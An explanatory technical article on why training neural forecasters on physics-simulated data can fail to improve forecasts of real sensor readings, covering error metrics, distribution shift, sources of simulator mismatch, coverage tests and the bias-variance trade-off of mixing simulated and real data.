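# Why training on physics-simulated data can fail to improve neural forecasts of real sensor data

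## Forecasting sensor readings with the help of a simulator

Time-series forecasting means predicting the future values of a quantity from its past values. Grid operators forecast the load on a line, plant engineers the temperature in a boiler, and hydrologists the level of a river, all from sensor readings taken at regular intervals. Neural networks can do this well, but only after training on many examples, and real measurements are often scarce. Where engineers know the physics of a system, they can write a simulator, a program that computes how the system evolves from equations, a starting condition and parameters such as a friction coefficient or a heat-loss rate. They can run it thousands of times and train the network on the output. Applying what the network learns from simulated data to measured data is usually called sim-to-real transfer. Sometimes it cuts the forecast error sharply,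 but it can also make no difference or make forecasts of real readings worse than they would have been without simulated data.

### The forecasting task

*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the standard procedure for training and testing a forecasting network. The record is a table with one row per channel (usually one sensor) and one column per time step. A frame slides along the table one step at a time. The network takes the first part of the frame, the look-back window, as input and predicts the remaining steps, up to a fixed horizon. Researchers use the earliest stretch of the record for training, the next for validation and the latest for testing. They rescale each channel by its mean and standard deviation over the training stretch, adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions, keep the version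 with the lowest validation error, and report its error on the test stretch.

Cutting a sensor record into overlapping frames makes it look larger than it is. The common Weather benchmark covers one year, with 52,696 time steps of 21 channels at ten-minute intervals. The 70% used for training covers about eight months and yields about 36,700 frames, each with 96 past and 96 future steps. But neighbouring frames share 191 of their 192 steps, and only 192 frames would fit end to end without overlap.

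Most recent forecasting networks output the whole horizon at once. In a rollout, the network predicts one step or a short block, then uses that prediction as part of its input for the next, so an early error carries into every later prediction. Rollouts are common in physics. In *Sim+Real*, Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the next frame of a water flow, then feed its predictions back in until it has forecast 10 or 20 frames.

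### Measuring the error

The usual error measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For *n* predicted values ŷ and true values y,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

The root mean squared error is in the same units as the sensor readings. Because it squares each error, one error of four degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of one degree.

To compare forecast errors for a thermometer and a flow meter, researchers divide the RMSE by a measure of the readings' scale, but they don't all use the same measure. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists the mean, the standard deviation and the range as divisors, all under the name NRMSE. Work on fluid flows often divides by the root-mean-square of the true values instead, and *LOGLO-FNO* (2025) gives "relative L2 error" as another name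 for this ratio.

Dividing the RMSE by the standard deviation instead of the root-mean-square reading can change the reported error by a factor of ten. If a tank's temperature averages 50 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a forecast with an RMSE of 2.5 °C has a normalized error of 0.5 by the first method and about 0.05 by the second. Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in Time*, note that the two versions differ only where the mean is not zero, which is nearly always the case for a raw temperature or pressure sensor.

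Dividing by the standard deviation gives the score a fixed meaning. A forecast that always gives the average of the true values scores exactly 1 (*Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, 2026), so a forecast that scores near 1 is about as accurate as that average. A second simple reference is persistence, which repeats the last reading for the whole horizon. *Electric Potential Patterns Forecasting in the Southern Hemisphere with Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) reports it beside the network's score. For a slowly changing sensor, persistence can score far below 1, so a network that beats the average is useful only if it also beats persistence.

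### Why measurements run short, and what a simulator adds

Real sensor data are scarce partly because they are expensive to collect. For *RealPDEBench*, a benchmark that pairs laboratory measurements with simulations of the same experiments, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) seeded a water tunnel with glass microspheres, lit them with a laser sheet and filmed them with high-speed cameras to recover the water's velocity. The benchmark has 736 trajectories, counting both real and simulated runs. Fusion research has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Real-time Tokamak Equilibrium Reconstruction Under Limited Experimental Data* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concerns a network that infers the magnetic field inside a fusion device from the sensors around it. The network reconstructs the present state and does not forecast, but the data problem is the same. Its training examples require expensive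 plasma discharges, and hardly any are available at the start of an experimental campaign. Of the 11,573 discharges in the archive, 7,286 passed screening.

A sensor on a working machine mostly records the same few operating conditions over and over, so cheap sensors do not solve the problem. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) notes that historical data on warehouse deliveries contains only the combinations of circumstances that actually occurred. Recorded faults are rarer still, because companies seldom let anyone break expensive equipment to collect data (*Learning to Hear Broken Motors*, 2025). Monitoring archives therefore consist almost entirely of healthy operation. Among the public collections of industrial sensor data that *FactoryNet* (2026) tabulates, one on bearings has 15 recordings, and the two from robot arms have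 just over 2,000 task executions each.

A simulator removes the limit on the amount of data. FactoryNet adds 41,744 simulated pick-and-place runs on five robot arms, 31,428 of them with a deliberate fault, to about 15,000 real executions. The researcher also chooses the conditions. In *Kalman Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Fault Detection in Combined Cycle Gas Turbines* (2026), the simulation creates a steam leak in a power plant by widening an opening in the model over a week, a fault that no operator would deliberately cause in a real boiler. A simulator can also compute quantities that the experiment does not measure. The laser method in the water tunnel measures only velocity, but the matching simulations that Rautela and colleagues use also contain the pressure at every point.

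Meng, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *When Physics Meets Machine Learning*, treat training on simulated data as one of several ways to make up for scarce data with physical knowledge. The others build the physics into the network's structure or into the quantity it minimises. Using simulated data has the practical advantage of leaving the network and training code unchanged.

To make an example, the researcher picks parameter values and a starting state, runs the simulator, and passes the computed state through an observation model. This part of the simulator converts the state into what a sensor would report, including noise, lag and missing channels. In the fusion work, He and colleagues compute what each magnetic probe would register and, in two of their three synthetic datasets, add random noise on a scale calibrated separately for each probe. The simulated series then goes through the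 same sliding window as a real one.

### Three training designs and one baseline

In **simulation-only training**, researchers train a model only on simulated series and test it on real ones. This is the only option for a machine that does not exist yet or a fault that has never happened.

**Pretraining and fine-tuning** means training the network on simulated data first, then continuing from the resulting weights on the available real data. *Sim2Real for Environmental Neural Processes* (2023) pretrains on ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that relies on a physical model, and fine-tunes on readings from weather stations. Only real data influence the weights during fine-tuning, so the network keeps what it learned from the simulator only where fine-tuning has not yet overwritten it.

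**Augmentation** adds simulated examples to the real training set. In *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) set the number of added series as a multiple of the size of the real training set and keep the validation and test sets purely real. Their added series come from statistical formulas rather than physics, but the design is the same. The weight given to the simulated data is a separate choice. Pooling 1,000 real examples with 9,000 simulated ones gives the simulated ones 90% of the weight in the training loss. Rautela and colleagues instead take one batch from each source at every update and weight the two equally, so the simulated data gets half the weight whatever the sizes of the two sets.

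Whichever design the researchers choose, the result means little without a **from-scratch baseline**, which is the same network with random initial weights, trained only on the available real data. He and colleagues give the baseline and the pretrained network the same real examples, and repeat the comparison with 1, 5, 25, 50 and 100% of the real training set, because a simulator's value depends on how much real data is available. They split the data by whole discharge, so that neighbouring moments of one discharge are never in both the training and test sets. They also pretrain only on simulations derived from training discharges, since a simulation based on a test discharge would leak that discharge's conditions. Rautela and colleagues reset the random seed before each run, so that every design starts from identical weights.

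The usual summary is the relative gain,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{E_{\text{scratch}} - E_{\text{sim}}}{E_{\text{scratch}}}$$

where E_scratch is the baseline's error on real test data and E_sim the error of the network that had simulated data. A negative gain is negative transfer: the simulated data made the forecasts worse. Gains from different papers need care, because Cazaux and colleagues compute theirs from mean squared error, and a 10% cut in squared error is only about a 5% cut in RMSE. Hu and colleagues add a measure of speed, the number of fine-tuning updates a pretrained network needs to match the baseline's best RMSE, divided by the number the baseline needed.

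A network trained only on simulated data is compared against a stronger baseline, one trained on real data. The sim-to-real gap is the accuracy the network loses relative to that baseline. Many papers, including Mian's and Rautela's, use the same phrase for the difference between the simulated and real data. That difference needs a separate name, distribution shift, because its size does not determine how much accuracy is lost.

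### Two distributions

Write *x* for a look-back window and *y* for the readings that follow it. A distribution assigns to every possible pair (*x*, *y*) how probable it is in a given source of data. The simulator, together with the researcher's choice of parameters and starting states, defines one distribution, p_sim(*x*, *y*). The real system and its sensors define another, p_real(*x*, *y*). Either one splits into two factors:

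$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, p(*x*), is how often each past *x* occurs, and the second, p(*y*|*x*), is what tends to follow a given past. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) uses the standard terms "covariate shift" for a change in p(*x*) with p(*y*|*x*) fixed, and "concept shift" for a change in p(*y*|*x*) with p(*x*) fixed.

A tank of hot water in a room at 20 °C shows the difference. Suppose the simulated tank loses 10% of its excess over room temperature every hour, so a run from 60 °C reads 60, 56, 52.4, 49.2. If the real tank cools by the same rule but usually starts at 80 °C, there is an input shift: the past readings differ, but the rule connecting past to future is the same. If the real tank instead has a heater, missing from the simulator, that keeps it from falling below 50 °C, the relation between past and future changes. The window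 60, 56, 52.4 can occur in both, but the next reading is 49.2 in the simulator and 50 in reality.

Real shifts seldom fit a single category. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies sensor replacement and recalibration as input shift, but in forecasting the same sensor usually supplies both *x* and *y*. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, past and future readings are both too high, and a tank cooling towards 20 °C appears to cool towards 22 °C. The relation between past and future readings therefore shifts as well.

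A third case matters most for simulators. Suppose the real tank loses 5% of its excess per hour, while every simulated tank loses 10%. The real readings are then 60, 58, 56.1, 54.3. Each of these temperatures could appear somewhere in the simulated data, but the sequence 60, 58, 56.1 never does. The window is out of distribution, meaning that it lies where the training data have few or no examples. Coverage is the extent to which real examples fall where simulated ones also occur, and it applies to whole windows, not single readings. A window with 96 steps of 21 channels contains 2,016 numbers, and each can be within its simulated range even when the combination is new.

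The usual split into covariate and concept shift works only when the training distribution covers the real inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that when some real inputs fall in regions where the training distribution has zero probability, the usual measure of the change in p(*y*|*x*) has no definite value. The simulator never produces 60, 58, 56.1, for example, so it gives no distribution of next readings to compare with the real one. Chen and Xia instead match each training input with nearby real inputs and compare what follows each.

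*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) takes a more cautious route and measures the change only on a set of inputs S that both sources cover. Let R_sim(*x*) be the network's average error on window *x* if the future follows the simulator, and R_real(*x*) the same if it follows reality. The rise in error from simulated to real data is then the sum of

$$\big(E_S[R_{sim}] - E_{sim}[R_{sim}]\big) + \big(E_S[R_{real}] - E_S[R_{sim}]\big) + \big(E_{real}[R_{real}] - E_S[R_{real}]\big)$$

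where E denotes an average over the windows of the named source. The middle term isolates the changed relation. The outer terms come from the changed mix of inputs, and the last one contains the real windows that no simulation resembles.

### Accurate on simulated data, no better on real data

Researchers normally hold back some simulated series and test the network on them. This check can confirm only that the network has learned the simulator's behaviour, because the held-back series also come from p_sim. In their delivery forecasts, Wang and colleagues run it separately from the test on real outcomes. He and colleagues warn that strong scores on synthetic tests do not establish accuracy on real discharges.

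Two forecasting rules for the tank can be equally accurate on simulated data but not on real data. Rule A subtracts a tenth of the tank's excess over 20 °C from the last reading. Rule B calculates the ratio between the last two drops and shrinks the next drop by the same ratio. Both rules forecast every simulated window perfectly, so their RMSE is zero on any number of held-back simulated runs. After simulated readings of 60, 56 and 52.4 °C, for example, each gives 49.16 °C. After real readings of 60, 58 and 56.1 °C, rule B gives 54.3 °C, which is correct, while rule A gives 52.5 °C, an error of 1.8 °C and the same as that of persistence.

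Even a million more simulated runs at the same heat-loss rate would not distinguish rule A from rule B, because a network scores the same on such data whichever rule it learns. Whether it ends up closer to A or to B depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the noise in the data.

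## How simulated data come to lie outside the real distribution

Consider a metal part that comes out of an oven at 80 °C and cools in a room at 20 °C. If it loses heat in proportion to its excess over room temperature, its temperature after *t* minutes is

$$T(t) = 20 + 60\,e^{-kt}$$

where the cooling rate *k* is the simulator's only parameter. A researcher who has never measured *k* draws it at random between 0.05 and 0.10 per minute, generates thousands of runs with one reading a minute, and trains a forecasting network on them. The network then has to forecast readings from a real part.

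Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap, and they classify its sources in several ways. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides them into errors in dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists a dynamics gap, an observation gap, a distribution gap (training does not cover the starting states and tasks that the robot meets) and an objective gap (success in the simulator is not the same as success in the real world). *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) adds timing errors.

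The objective gap hardly arises in forecasting, because the target is the next reading. The dynamics gap needs to be split in two, because a researcher can correct a wrong parameter value by changing a number but must change the equations to add a missing process. That leaves four causes.

### Wrong or too narrow parameter values

The real part cools at *k* = 0.15. After ten minutes it is at 33.4 °C, while the simulated parts are between 42.1 °C (*k* = 0.10) and 56.4 °C (*k* = 0.05). As with the tank in the previous section, each reading is ordinary on its own, but the real part cools faster than any simulated one. It loses 14% of its excess temperature each minute, compared with 5% to 10% for the simulated parts.

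Suppose the network receives the first five minutes of real readings, which end at 48.3 °C, and continues them at the fastest cooling rate in its training data. It forecasts 37.2 °C for minute ten, which is 3.8 °C too warm. The error peaks at 4.2 °C about eight minutes into the forecast, then shrinks as both curves flatten towards room temperature. The forecasts are too warm for every part, so averaging over many of them does not remove the error.

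Aljalbout and colleagues point out that friction, aerodynamic and inertia values are hard to measure and can change as parts wear, so ranges like this one can be wrong. The numerical method can also shift a parameter's effective value. If the simulator advances the cooling equation in coarse five-minute steps, a run with *k* = 0.10 halves its excess at each step, as an exact solution with *k* = 0.14 would. Fitting *k* to real readings, or drawing it from a much wider range, corrects these errors as long as the equation is right.

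### Structural error

A process missing from the simulator does not always cause structural error. If a draught carries off extra heat in proportion to the same excess over 20 °C, the two losses add up, and a single *k* of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 describes both. Now stand the part on a water-cooled plate at 10 °C instead. It loses heat to the air at a rate of 0.10 and to the plate at a rate of 0.05:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.10\,(T-20) - 0.05\,(T-10)$$

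The real part now reaches 30.8 °C after ten minutes and eventually settles at 16.7 °C. No value of *k* takes a simulated part below 20 °C. The researcher can still fit a *k*, but the best value rises as the part cools, from 0.16 at 80 °C to 0.20 at 30 °C and 0.25 at 25 °C. The real part cools past 20 °C after about 20 minutes, but a network trained on the simulator has learned that parts stop cooling there, so its long-range forecast is 3.3 °C too warm.

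*Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Jang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of a structural error directly. The simulator computes a frictionless pendulum, and a second program with damping stands in for reality. The network estimates the pendulum's natural frequency and starting phase from a recorded swing rather than making a forecast. As the damping increased, the network assigned less and less probability to values near the true ones. But a small structural error can be harmless. In the same study's epidemic model, the program standing in for reality reported some weekend infections on Monday. The network trained only on the plain simulator did as well as the networks that Jang and colleagues adapted, with an RMSE of 0.059 against 0.058 to 0.060.

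### A poor observation model

Suppose the researcher corrects *k* to 0.15 and removes the plate, so that the simulated temperature is exactly right. The real thermometer sits in a thick sleeve, so its reading *S* lags behind the part's temperature *T*. The reading follows dS/dt = (T − S)/2, with a time constant of two minutes.

| Minute | Fastest original run (*k* = 0.10) | Real part (*k* = 0.15) | Reading of the slow sensor |
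|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 74.3 | 71.6 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 69.1 | 64.4 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 64.4 | 58.3 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 42.1 | 33.4 | 39.0 |

In every simulated run, each drop is smaller than the one before. The slow sensor's first drops are 1.8, 4.1 and 5.1 °C, a pattern that no value of *k* produces. The first drop alone looks like a cooling rate of 0.03, a fifth of the true rate. If a network trained on the original runs continues from the first two readings at 0.05, the slowest rate it was trained on, it forecasts 57 °C for minute ten, when the sensor will read 39 °C.

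Noise can reverse the ranking of the previous section's rule A (subtract a tenth of the excess) and rule B (shrink each drop by the ratio of the last two). Suppose the true temperatures are 30.0, 28.6, 27.4 and then 26.4 °C, but the sensor reads the second one half a degree too high. From the first three readings, rule B forecasts 24.2 °C, an error of 2.2 °C, while rule A is off by only 0.3 °C. Noise-free training data do not penalize the network for using rule B.

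Other sensor faults also make real readings differ from simulated ones. Thermometer drift shifts the temperature at which real parts appear to settle, while every simulated part settles at 20 °C. A sensor that reports whole degrees repeats the same value for minutes and then jumps, while a simulated reading falls a little every minute. The simulator may also supply a channel that the plant does not record, such as the room temperature. A network trained with that channel needs a filler value in its place when it runs on plant data, which creates a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

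### Unrealistic inputs and starting conditions

A simulator with the right equation, parameters and sensor model still gives a poor training set if its runs don't cover the conditions in the real data. Here every simulated run starts at 80 °C in a still room at exactly 20 °C, but real parts may leave the oven at anything from 60 to 120 °C. An open door can cool the room to 12 °C for ten minutes, and a hotter part set down nearby can make the reading rise, which never happens in the simulated data. Even a real part whose surface starts at 80 °C can differ from the simulated one. After a short stay in the oven its core is still cool, so the surface temperature falls quickly at first as heat flows inwards.

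Simulators model disturbances particularly poorly. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators typically leave out random disturbances or add them as simple Gaussian noise, without the correlations over time and space that real ones have. Simulators also usually represent people as simplified agents that move in predefined patterns.

Simulated data can also contain real conditions in the wrong proportions. If every simulated run covers the first ten minutes of cooling, but the real sensor spends most of the day near room temperature, the network trains mainly on conditions that are rare in the real data.

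### Why a network fails where the equation would not

The cooling equation is as valid at 120 °C, or at *k* = 0.15, as it is inside the simulated ranges, but a network trained on its output learns only a function that matches the equation at the training examples.

The simplest possible network for this problem receives *k* and returns the temperature after ten minutes. Most networks use an activation function such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond the last training example it continues along a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves this for two-layer networks under a simplified model of training, and finds the same behaviour in experiments with different depths, widths and learning rates. If the last piece follows the slope of the true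 curve at *k* = 0.10, the network returns 31.0 °C at *k* = 0.15, where the true value is 33.4 °C. At *k* = 0.30 it returns −2 °C for a part in a room at 20 °C. Networks with the tanh activation flatten out instead, as *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) describes. A network that levelled off at 42.1 °C would be 8.7 °C too warm at *k* = 0.15.

Neural networks do not always fail outside the range of their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows that a ReLU network can extrapolate indefinitely when the true function consists of straight pieces and the training data include every bend. In its counterexample, a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not produce the other forty-seven. A hot start can therefore be harmless for the cooling part. If *k* is fixed at 0.10, the next reading is always 20 + 0.905 × (T − 20), a straight line,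 and a network trained up to 80 °C can follow it to 120 °C. When *k* varies from part to part, the network has to infer it from ratios between readings, which are not linear functions of the readings. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* finds that recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, also extrapolate reasonably well when the recent past is a reliable guide to what follows.

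Engineering simulations provide a clean test, because the same program can generate both the training and the test data. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) used simulations of hot rolling, sheet-metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks to train networks on one region of the parameter space and test them on another. They describe large losses of accuracy outside the training region as common for such networks, even though the equations are the same in both regions.

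### Measured mismatch in two small laboratories

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices to provide real data from systems with well-understood physics. One is a wind tunnel with an intake fan, an exhaust fan, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a light tunnel in which light passes through two rotating polarizers to a sensor or camera. They also wrote simulators of both devices at increasing levels of detail and compared them with the measurements. The wind tunnel alone shows three of the four causes.

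The fans never turn below a minimum speed unless they are off. The manufacturer gives this minimum as about 20% of full speed, but Gamella and colleagues measured about 10%. A simulator that used the manufacturer's figure would make a fan at its minimum speed turn about twice as fast as the real one. Because pressure grows with the square of speed, the simulated pressure would be about four times the real value.

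The structural errors are harder to correct. The two simplest pressure models have no term for the hatch, so opening it has no effect in the simulation, whatever the parameter values. The third includes the hatch but, like the others, treats the two fans as independent. In the real tunnel, each fan makes the other easier or harder to turn, by an amount that depends on the hatch.

Most of the models also leave out sensor noise and saturation, the point beyond which a sensor's reading stops rising. Manufacturing differences make two barometers in the tunnel read 7.1 pascals apart, while a fan at full speed produces at most about 75 pascals. When a fan switches off, its speed sensor stops sending a signal and the record repeats the last measured speed, while the simulator outputs zero.

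Such details can be enough to make a network fail. Gamella and colleagues trained one on real pressure curves to estimate the position of the hatch. It failed after they raised the number of barometer readings averaged into each measurement to eight, even though averaging more readings makes the data less noisy.

Other groups have used the wind tunnel to test networks trained only on a simulator. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes a task in which the network receives 50 pressure readings after a short burst of the intake fan and estimates the hatch position on a scale from 0 to 45. On this task, Jang and colleagues' simulator-trained network had an RMSE of 7.8 on real readings. Always answering with the midpoint would give about 13 if the positions are evenly distributed, so the network did learn something from the simulator.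 Jang and colleagues then used real readings with unknown hatch positions to learn a translation from real curves to simulator-like ones, and the error fell to 4.1. Nearly half of the original error therefore came from the difference between real and simulated readings.

Synthetic tests can miss such failures. Gamella and colleagues tested an equation-searching program on synthetic light readings with Gaussian noise, and it recovered the correct law of polarized light every time. On real readings, its answer depended on the random starting point. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) reports a similar fault, which the synthetic tests could not reveal, in pretrained forecasting models that take known inputs alongside past readings. In the wind tunnel, the response of their pressure forecasts to the intake fan was only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect. Further training raised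 this to about 0.7 times, but in the light tunnel it made the response too strong, at 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect.

### Testing coverage with a classifier

Before training a forecaster on simulated data, a researcher can compare the data with some real readings. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a general method that turns this comparison into a classification problem, and the method can be applied to sensor windows.

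1. Take equal numbers of real and simulated windows, rescale them in the same way, and label each by its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training and a test set, with all windows from one run on the same side.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance. If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy on *n* independent test windows is roughly normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√*n*).

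With 200 test windows, a classifier's accuracy is significant at the 5% level if it is above about 56%, and with 1,000 windows if it is above about 53%. Small tests often miss real differences. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% exceeds the threshold 41% of the time with 200 windows and 94% with 1,000.

A useful control is to train the same classifier to distinguish two halves of the real data. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) did this for a learned simulator of fruit flies, and the control classifier scored about 0.5. A classifier trained on the flies' velocities separated real from simulated movement with an accuracy of 0.92 from the first four simulated frames, although the differences were not obvious to experts.

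An accuracy near 0.5 is weak evidence that the data match. *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026), which applies the test to whole days of simulated wind, notes that such a result shows only that this particular classifier found no difference. *Adversarial Causal Tuning for Realistic Time-series Generation* (2025) reports that a single fixed classifier had led earlier researchers to believe their generated series matched several real datasets, but its own experiments contradicted this. A classifier that receives only the look-back windows cannot detect a change in what follows them, so the test is worth repeating with the future readings included.

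High accuracy does not prove poor coverage either, because the classifier can pick up any difference between the two distributions. Suppose the researcher draws the cooling rate *k* from 0.05 to 0.30 and every real part cools at 0.15. A classifier that labels a window "real" whenever its cooling rate lies between 0.14 and 0.16 is right for every real window and for 92% of the simulated ones. Its accuracy is 96%, yet every real window has close simulated neighbours. To judge coverage, the researcher has to look at the classifier's estimate of the probability that each individual window is real. The real windows with probabilities close to 1 are least like the simulated data.

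### Differences that do not matter for the forecast

The classifier can also distinguish simulated from real data by a difference that is irrelevant to the forecast. If the real thermometer rounds to a tenth of a degree and the simulator does not, the second decimal place identifies the source almost every time, even though rounding changes each reading by at most 0.05 °C. The classifier's training rewards any feature that separates the two sources, regardless of its effect on forecast error.

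*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for distinguishing harmful shifts from benign ones, which change the data without much effect on performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for models that classify rows of tables. It notes that tests comparing only the inputs also raise alarms for benign shifts. Its method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on a small labelled reference set. If this is easy, the shift is probably harmful. Across 14 datasets, this signal tracked how much harm a shift did rather than how large it was, although the mathematical guarantee covers only severe shifts.

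A more direct check for forecasting is to train a small forecaster on generated data and measure its error on real windows. *Wavelet Flow Matching for Time Series* (2026) reports this error as a predictive score, alongside a discriminative score, which is how far a classifier's accuracy at telling real from generated data is from 0.5. *CENTS* (2025), which generates electricity-consumption series, also separates the two kinds of score because resemblance to real data does not necessarily measure usefulness for another task.

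The classifier's accuracy can still serve as a rough measure of distance. Setinek and colleagues convert it to the Proxy A-Distance, usually defined as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The distance is 0 for indistinguishable data and 2 for perfectly separable data. Their easiest motor shift scores 0.21 (about 55% accuracy), and their hardest heatsink shift scores 1.995 (nearly 100%).

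### Distances, spectra and summary statistics

The second test measures how far each real window is from the nearest simulated one. The researcher rescales the channels and finds the smallest root-mean-square difference between the real window and any simulated window. Repeating the calculation for held-back simulated windows shows what distance is normal. In the cooling example, with 1,000 runs from the original range, a new simulated run is about 0.01 °C from its nearest neighbour. The first ten minutes of the real part at *k* = 0.15 are about 5 °C from the nearest simulated window.

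Unlike the classifier's accuracy, this distance ignores simulated windows that have no real counterpart, so it measures coverage more directly. But two recordings of the same cooling, each with random errors of 0.5 °C, differ by about 0.7 °C, and this noise hides any smaller shift. The distance also weights every reading equally, whether or not the forecast depends on it.

Spectra and summary statistics are cruder, but they often point to the cause. For each window, the researcher computes statistics such as the mean, the spread, the correlation between channels and a fitted cooling rate, then compares their histograms for real and simulated data. If the fitted rates are around 0.15 in the real data but range from 0.05 to 0.10 in the simulation, the cooling rate is the faulty parameter. Correlations can reveal a missing interaction. When fan loads vary independently, fan speeds are uncorrelated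 in a simulator with uncoupled fans but correlated in the real wind tunnel.

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. The slow thermometer passes a one-hour oscillation almost unchanged but cuts a four-minute oscillation to 30% of its size. Random noise adds the same amount at every frequency. If the simulated spectrum is too high at high frequencies, the simulator probably lacks the sensor's lag, and if it is too low there, it probably lacks noise. All these comparisons cover only the quantities the researcher chose, so they can miss other errors. For example, starting temperatures and cooling rates can each have the right histogram even if the simulator pairs them wrongly.

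When the statistics do not identify the cause, *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same commands in the simulator and on the hardware and comparing the responses. In the cooling example, the researcher would heat the part to 80 °C, record the readings as it cools, and run the simulator from the same start with many values of *k*. If one value fits the whole curve, the range of *k* was wrong. If none does, a second, faster thermometer on the part shows whether the simulator models the sensor or the physics incorrectly.

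## When biased extra data help and when they hurt

Simulated data that differ from the real data can still improve a forecast if the real data are scarce enough. An estimate from a few real readings is noisy but right on average, while an estimate from a simulator hardly varies but can be wrong by the same amount every time. The best mixture of the two depends on how large each error is.

### One temperature from two sources

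A tank sits at a steady temperature θ. A thermometer gives *n* readings, each equal to θ plus random noise with variance σ². Their average x̄ is right on average and has variance σ²/*n*. A simulator of the same tank returns θ + *b* on every run. The engineer doesn't know *b*, and running the simulator again gives the same answer. Putting weight *w* on the simulator gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta = (1-w)\,\bar{x} + w\,(\theta + b)$$

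The error of this estimate is (1−*w*)(x̄ − θ) + *wb*. Squaring it produces a cross term, but x̄ − θ averages to zero, so the cross term does too. The expected squared error is therefore

$$E(w) = (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + w^2 b^2$$

The first part is variance, which falls as *w* rises, and the second is squared bias, which grows with *w*. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so −2(1−*w*)σ²/*n* + 2*wb*² = 0, and

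$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n + b^2}, \qquad E(w^*) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n + \sigma^2/b^2}$$

Substituting *w*\* into *E* gives the second formula. Real readings alone have an error of σ²/*n*, so at the best weight the simulator reduces error as much as σ²/*b*² extra real readings would, however often the engineer runs it. With noise of σ = 1 °C and a simulator that is 0.2 °C off, that is 25 readings.

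| Real readings | Error, real data only | Best weight on simulator | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.71 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.0080 | 0.0325 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.024 | 0.00098 | 0.0324 |

With 10 real readings, 25 more make a large difference, and the best mix of real and simulated data cuts the squared error by 71%. With 100 real readings the cut is 20%, and with 1,000 it is 2.4%.

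In forecasting, the improvement looks even smaller because researchers measure error against later readings, which are also noisy. With 10 real readings, the squared error against a new thermometer reading falls only from 1.100 to 1.029, which lowers RMSE by about 3%.

### What pooling does to the weight

Pooling 100 real readings with 900 simulated ones gives the simulator a weight of 0.9, and the error rises from 0.010 to 0.0325. With 10 real readings, the same weight cuts the error by two thirds.

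The formula for *E*(*w*) shows that simulated data lower the error when their weight is below 2*w*\* and raise it when their weight is above that. With 100 real readings, the limit is 0.4. Adding 25 simulated readings gives the lowest error, adding up to 66 still helps, and adding 67 or more gives a larger error than using the real readings alone.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyze the general case, in which the simulated readings are noisy too. In the tank example, adding noise of variance 1 to each of the 900 simulated readings raises the pooled error only slightly, to 0.0334. As the number of simulated readings grows, the noise averages out and the pooled error approaches *b*² = 0.04, the error of using the simulator alone. Jain and colleagues also found in a text-classification experiment that adding more reviews from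 a different website could make an unweighted model worse.

The same U-shaped curve, in which error first falls and then rises as the simulated share grows, appears in theory that covers more than averages. Shidani and Farghly (2025) derive it in *Beyond Real Data* from algorithmic stability, a measure of how little a trained model changes when one training example changes. They find that the best ratio of synthetic to real data depends on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is roughly how far the synthetic examples would have to move to match the real ones.

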